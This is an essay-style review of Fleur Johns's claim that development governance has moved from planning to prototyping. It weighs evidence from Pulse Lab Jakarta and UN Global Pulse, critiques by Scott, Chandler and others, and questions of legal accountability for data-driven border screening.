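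UN Global Pulse, the parent organisation, has moved in a similar direction. In 2024 it gave UN teams money and advice to turn pilots into larger programmes, according to its *Annual Narrative Report 2024* (2025). Its next annual report, *Scaling What Matters* (2026), covers work on territorial planning in Colombia and on the UN's cooperation framework for Uganda. UN Global Pulse promotes that report as describing a move away from "isolated innovation pilots" towards solutions for the whole system.

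The organisation that Johns chose to represent prototyping now spends much of its effort on helping planners and expanding successful pilots, which favours the critics. Its annual reports are partly written for donors, who like to hear about "scaling", but they show this shift consistently. The organisation still runs experiments, and the Jakarta centre still tests ideas with the people who will use them.

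### Evidence that would settle it

Johns and her critics all expect governments to keep writing plans, so the existence of plans is no longer a useful test. It would be more informative to find out what happens when a prototype conflicts with a plan. Indonesia replaced its national strategy for financial inclusion in December 2020, the year the #TabunginAja campaign ended. A researcher could compare the old and new strategies, and the drafts in between, to see whether the failure of the messages changed anything. If the council kept the same approach to saving and only commissioned better messages, the prototype was being used to carry out the plan.

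One could also see what happens when a tool stops working. Officials who lose the inflation dashboard can wait a few weeks for the official figure, so the dashboard only supplements that figure, though perhaps usefully. But if a rule required the government to release food aid whenever a live index passed a certain level, nobody could apply the rule without the index.

Researchers could use the school meals programme to check whether policy itself has changed. Governments have always amended large programmes after complaints, so amendments alone would be weak evidence for Johns's account. The evidence would be much stronger if officials issued rules that they openly called provisional, said in advance what they hoped to learn, and changed who received meals because of the data. Budgets and dated regulations would record most of this.

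Desai and Lang's suggestion that ministries are remaking themselves needs different evidence. According to Pulse Lab Jakarta, BAPPENAS had sent the lab more than fifty proposals for joint research by the end of 2019. That shows plenty of interest, but new permanent posts, shared data standards and money set aside for maintaining tools would show that the ministry had reorganised its own work. To support a claim about states in general, researchers would have to look for the same signs in ministries that have never had a UN lab nearby. They would also need to spend time with the planners, since project documents describe what a dashboard can do but seldom record whether anyone opened it before making a decision.

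## What the argument means for critics and for legal accountability

Johns's second claim targets critique of planners and data scientists, meaning scholarship that exposes the power relations and blind spots in how institutions govern. She writes that it is "quite possible" that institutions have "blunted or outrun" the standard tools of reform-minded international lawyers.

### Advice that institutions already take

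Critics who follow Scott ask officials to respect practical know-how, take small steps and listen to people on the ground. Staff at places like Pulse Lab Jakarta already say they want to do this. A critic who asks them for more local insight therefore helps them do their existing job a little better. Johns says that criticism which once seemed radical may now come across as "projects of minimal optimisation".

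Johns writes that the people whose practical intelligence Scott championed now seem more central to development work, but "without (arguably) much apparent change in its politics or material effects". In 2022 she dropped the qualification, writing that states and international organisations had "metabolized" their critics' arguments without giving up any "legacy power". A street vendor in the lab's Java study, for example, may get an interview and even a better payment app, but still have no say over whether the government should promote payment apps.

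Scott half expected this, conceding near the start of his book that the states he was criticising "have for the most part vanished or have drastically curbed their ambitions". Johns thinks Scott's way of analysing the state is still instructive, even if his findings may be out of date.

### Whether absorbed criticism loses its force

Criticism can still work after institutions have absorbed it. If officials have only picked up the critics' vocabulary, critics can hold them to it. Any reader of Scott could complain that the lab never asked the street vendors whether they needed a payment app. The lab would find this harder to dismiss than a Tanzanian planner in the 1970s would have, because the lab says it starts from users' needs.

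Leiter and Petersmann also think the older criticism still applies. In *Tech-based Prototypes in Climate Governance*, they argue that the spread of identical tools concentrates power in the companies that develop them, even if a start-up tests its product carefully in one place. They cite Irani's work on hackathons, where the rush to build software leaves no time for the slow work of forming coalitions and debating. A city could collect thousands of reactions to a prototype in two weeks without anyone debating whether to build it.

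Prototyping also does not address the political half of Scott's diagnosis. A lab can adopt all his advice about small steps and local knowledge without making an authoritarian state any milder or its people any better able to resist it. Institutions have plainly not absorbed Johns's own complaint that power has not shifted. Her argument supports the claim that critics achieve little by asking for more local knowledge from an institution that really does gather it, but not the broader claim that critique in general is in crisis.

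Johns also gives little evidence that the distribution of power has not changed, and she does not explain what keeps it the same. The special issue's editors ask what else persists if practices change and outcomes do not. If the answer is that the same donors pay for the projects, outcomes would have stayed the same under either planning or prototyping, and the absorption of critique would explain very little.

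### Aid workers in Nairobi

Chandler agrees with Johns that the criticism Scott inspired is no longer adequate, and he offers an explanation for why so little changes. In May 2016 he interviewed staff at international agencies in Nairobi. Concern Worldwide's programmes director in Kenya told him that working on extreme poverty had forced the charity to stop acting as if it could "just solve problems" and to study the differences within each community. A manager at Ushahidi, which provides a digital platform, thought 90 per cent of the answer was helping communities use their own knowledge. She wanted aid agencies to consider radio programmes and focus groups, "not just fancy dashboards".

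In Chandler's account, this closer attention made the agencies' position worse. The more detail they gathered, the more each problem broke up into others that an outsider could not grasp. Some agencies then treated not knowing as a virtue. They stopped promising solutions and presented development work as an open-ended encounter from which both sides would learn.

Chandler objects that the two sides do not meet as equals. He draws on critical black studies, a field that examines how slavery and colonialism shaped the modern idea of the human being. Chandler thinks racial hierarchy shapes who counts as a full person, so Western experts cannot correct it by listening better, as they could if it were only a mistake in what they know. He borrows the image of a slave ship, on which an encounter may look mutual from the deck but not from the hold. He concludes that the people the new approach empowered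 in Nairobi were the development workers.

The interviews don't support all of this. Chandler says he uses them purely as illustration, and the people he quotes are agency staff, so they show how aid workers understand their jobs rather than what Kenyans gained or lost. His claim about race rests mainly on the philosophers he cites. But a more modest version would be easy to check. A researcher could find out who controls a project's budget and who can end it, and whether either changed when the agency became more open. If neither had changed, Chandler would have good evidence that openness had not altered the hierarchy.

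### Criticism by use

In 2022, Johns answered her own challenge by proposing "use-as-internal-critique", which might make the politics of prototyping "leverageable". People who release a prototype want to see how others respond to it, so anyone who uses it has a little influence over what happens next. Critics could use that influence. A vendors' association, for example, might take the lab's map of banks and cash machines, point out that the nearest branch is open only while the vendors are at their stalls, and press the government about opening hours.

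In the 2019 article, Johns argued that critics could not claim to be "beyond complicity" and should look closely at everyday technical work. She has continued in that direction. Du and Johns (2026), in *Encounters in International Law*, discuss her book *#Help*, which studies digital humanitarianism through its "interfaces", and her Kirby Lecture on how digital technology unsettles the idea of the state that international lawyers rely on.

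Criticism by use excludes many of the people in Johns's account, because they never use a prototype. The phone subscribers who fled the volcano on Ambae supplied the data for the lab's estimates, but they had no tool to criticise. The makers of a prototype also choose how to interpret the response. After the #TabunginAja campaign failed, its partners could have asked whether the banking agents' customers had any loose change to save, but they drew lessons about testing instead.

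Desai and Lang see a similar opening for critics in the modular attachments they describe, since critics can help decide how a tool connects to the rest of government, or whether to discard it. Gandorfer (2022), in *Down and Dirty in the Field of Play*, is less confident that getting involved is enough. Gandorfer compares start-up societies, whose founders experiment with government by cryptocurrency technology, with the experiments of scholars who want to move beyond critique, and argues that both groups still work by drawing a line between two sides and rejecting one of them. Critics are complicit because they share this habit, and they would bring it into any lab they joined. Gandorfer wants legal thinkers to become better at leaving things undetermined. That may suit scholars, but people detained by the state need a definite answer.

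The editors worry, more practically, that critics who pride themselves on getting their hands dirty may become "enamored with complicity" until nobody can tell them apart from the experimenters. The editors ask at what point this amounts to capture, and leave the question open.

### The World Bank's lawyers

One of the editors has since published a case that helps to answer this question. *The Critic Is Not the One Who Debunks, but the One Who Assembles* (Van Den Meerssche, 2025) takes up Johns's remark that the "old nemeses" of critical international lawyers have learned some new steps, and applies it to the legal department of the World Bank.

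Ibrahim Shihata, the Bank's General Counsel from 1983 to 2000, insisted that the Bank was "not a world government" and could do only what its founding treaty allowed. A legal memorandum from before 2003 concluded that the Bank could not pay for policing, because police power belongs to the sovereign state. Roberto Dañino, who became General Counsel in 2003, found that others in the Bank had begun to avoid the legal department, and he blamed lawyers who always said no. He wanted to replace the "why not" lawyer with the "how to" lawyer. His 2006 opinion on criminal justice replaced the blanket ban with risk management. Staff would classify possible projects as green, yellow or red, and lawyers would not need a central place on the committee in charge.

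Van Den Meerssche takes this as a reason for critics to study templates and office habits, and how they fit together, instead of unmasking large forces behind them. The case also gives critics reason for caution, because Dañino's lawyers were to get closer to the Bank's work by giving up much of their power to stop it. This suggests asking whether a critic who joins a prototyping team can still say no, and whether refusing has any effect. Dañino did not win completely, since some of his own staff called the new standards unlawyerly and his opinion never gained full acceptance in the Bank. The old department was not especially open either, since only Shihata formally published legal opinions.

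In Völkerrechtsblog's *Governmentalities of Disorder* (2024), Van Den Meerssche warns that breaking up fixed legal categories is not inherently progressive. Technology investors such as Peter Thiel also want freedom from the state, and people who oppose them may need the state's institutions to do so. This usefully corrects the assumption, common among Scott's admirers, that anything that weakens a central plan helps the people subject to it.

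*Conclusion* (Desai 2023), the last chapter of a book on rule of law reformers, also cites Johns's article. The reformers Desai studies keep insisting that nobody knows what the rule of law really is, which keeps every arrangement they make provisional. He hopes that his study of this "expert ignorance" will help scholars who share Johns's concern about critique. These later works come from a fairly small group of scholars. Desai wrote for the special issue that Van Den Meerssche edited, and Van Den Meerssche and Johns are two of the three editors of *Global Governance by Data* (2026), to which Gandorfer contributed. The later works show that specialists find the argument fruitful, but not that lawyers in general accept it.

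### From critics to courts

The passages that these scholars quote from Johns's article address critics of international law and development. They offer no doctrine of judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body has acted lawfully, so any conclusion about legal accountability is an inference from her account. Two works on other questions help with that inference.

Bell, in *It's law Jim, but not as we know it*, writes about "ungovernance", in which people work around their disagreements over what government is for. Lawmakers normally aim for clear and stable rules, but Bell argues that ungovernance needs its own legal techniques, such as repeatedly making constitutions, resetting arrangements by law, and legally postponing a settlement. This suggests that a provisional policy can still be subject to law. If officials used legal powers to keep a question open, a court can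 ask whether they had those powers. However, Bell is writing about disputes over the state itself, which are much larger matters than a piece of software.

Fourcade and Gordon's *Learning Like a State* (2020) is closer to Johns's subject. It examines governments that rely on machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data. People used to trust an official's decision partly because of the official's training and professional standards, and partly because somebody could question the official's reasoning afterwards. Fourcade and Gordon argue that automation weakens both grounds for trust. They cite Virginia Eubanks's research on social services, in which a front-line worker begins to doubt her own judgement when the computer's result differs from it.

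They do not idealise the old official, whom they call "sometimes corrupt, often prejudiced, frequently incompetent". They also doubt that publishing data is enough to keep a government accountable, because officials can release every bus timetable in the country without revealing anything about how they use their power.

### A traveller at the border

The border system that the special issue's editors mention is the UK Home Office's Border Risking and Targeting Capability. According to the Home Office, it works in real time and looks for hidden relationships in the data so that the department can target its interventions better.

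Suppose the system flags a woman arriving at an airport, and an officer questions her for so long that she misses a connecting flight. A private company supplied part of the software, and the department has replaced it by the time she complains. This example is invented, but each detail fits the way of governing that Johns describes. The answers that follow are inferences, except where they come from a named source.

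To complain, the woman has to identify a decision. The most obvious is the officer's choice to stop her, but the officer may have done little more than follow the flag. Before that, somebody chose how high a score would trigger a flag, and somebody approved that version of the software. If the Home Office regards the system as a prototype, it might say that it has not settled on a policy yet. This would be a poor answer, because she missed her flight even if the policy was provisional. A court could reasonably treat each use on a real traveller as a decision, and the release of each version as another, with a date and a responsible official. Constant revision does not prevent this. The Security Council kept adjusting its sanctions on Iraq through resolutions that anyone could read.

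The traveller will also want to know why the officer stopped her. The officer can say that the system flagged her, and an analyst can say that people with similar records have broken the rules before. Neither answer does much to explain what was suspicious about her. The European Commission's 2020 strategy on AI at borders also aims to find patterns that nobody had previously thought strange. If such a pattern led to the stop, there may have been no suspicion for anyone to explain. Van Den Meerssche argues on Völkerrechtsblog that data systems treat people as members of temporary clusters, which form and dissolve as the data changes. A traveller who suspects discrimination would therefore struggle to find the others in her cluster and compare experiences.

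It would help to ask both the officer and the department for reasons. The officer should be able to say what, apart from the score, justified keeping her so long. The department should be able to show why it trusted the pattern, including how often it is wrong and for whom. Here software may even have an advantage over an officer's hunch, because testers can run it on thousands of old records and count whom it flags.

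Legal accountability is more complicated when a company supplies the filter. As Fourcade and Gordon explain, public bodies often lack the money and expertise to build their own filters for data, so they buy them from companies. American criminal courts use a risk assessment from Northpointe, and police in many cities rely on software from Palantir. When Pulse Lab Jakarta used a commercial platform to sort tweets about electricity, a mistake would have given the ministry a wrong idea of public opinion. At a border, a mistake can lead officers to detain a traveller for an afternoon. She has no contract with the company and did not choose it. The Home Office did, so it should answer to her for the result. It can do that only if its contract gives it access to the company's tests and records, and a department that cannot explain a filter should not use it to stop people.

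A court order to stop using the old software would achieve nothing for her, since the department has already stopped. But the flag may still be on her record, and other agencies may have copied it. If the developers trained the new version on the old one's results, her wrongful stop may also have influenced the new version. Useful remedies would include correcting the records, compensating her, and checking whom else the old version had flagged by mistake. All of them depend on the department having kept the old version and a log of its results. People who say they release prototypes in order to learn should keep both anyway, because they need them to find out whether the new version is any better.

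These remedies come after the harm. Fourcade and Gordon want people to have a say earlier. In the approach they call "seeing like a citizen", the people a government governs have the legal and political power to decide what it measures and why. This is more demanding than criticism by use, because people do not have to wait for officials to release something. But it is hardest to apply at a border, where many of the people officials stop are citizens of other countries and have no vote in the country measuring them.
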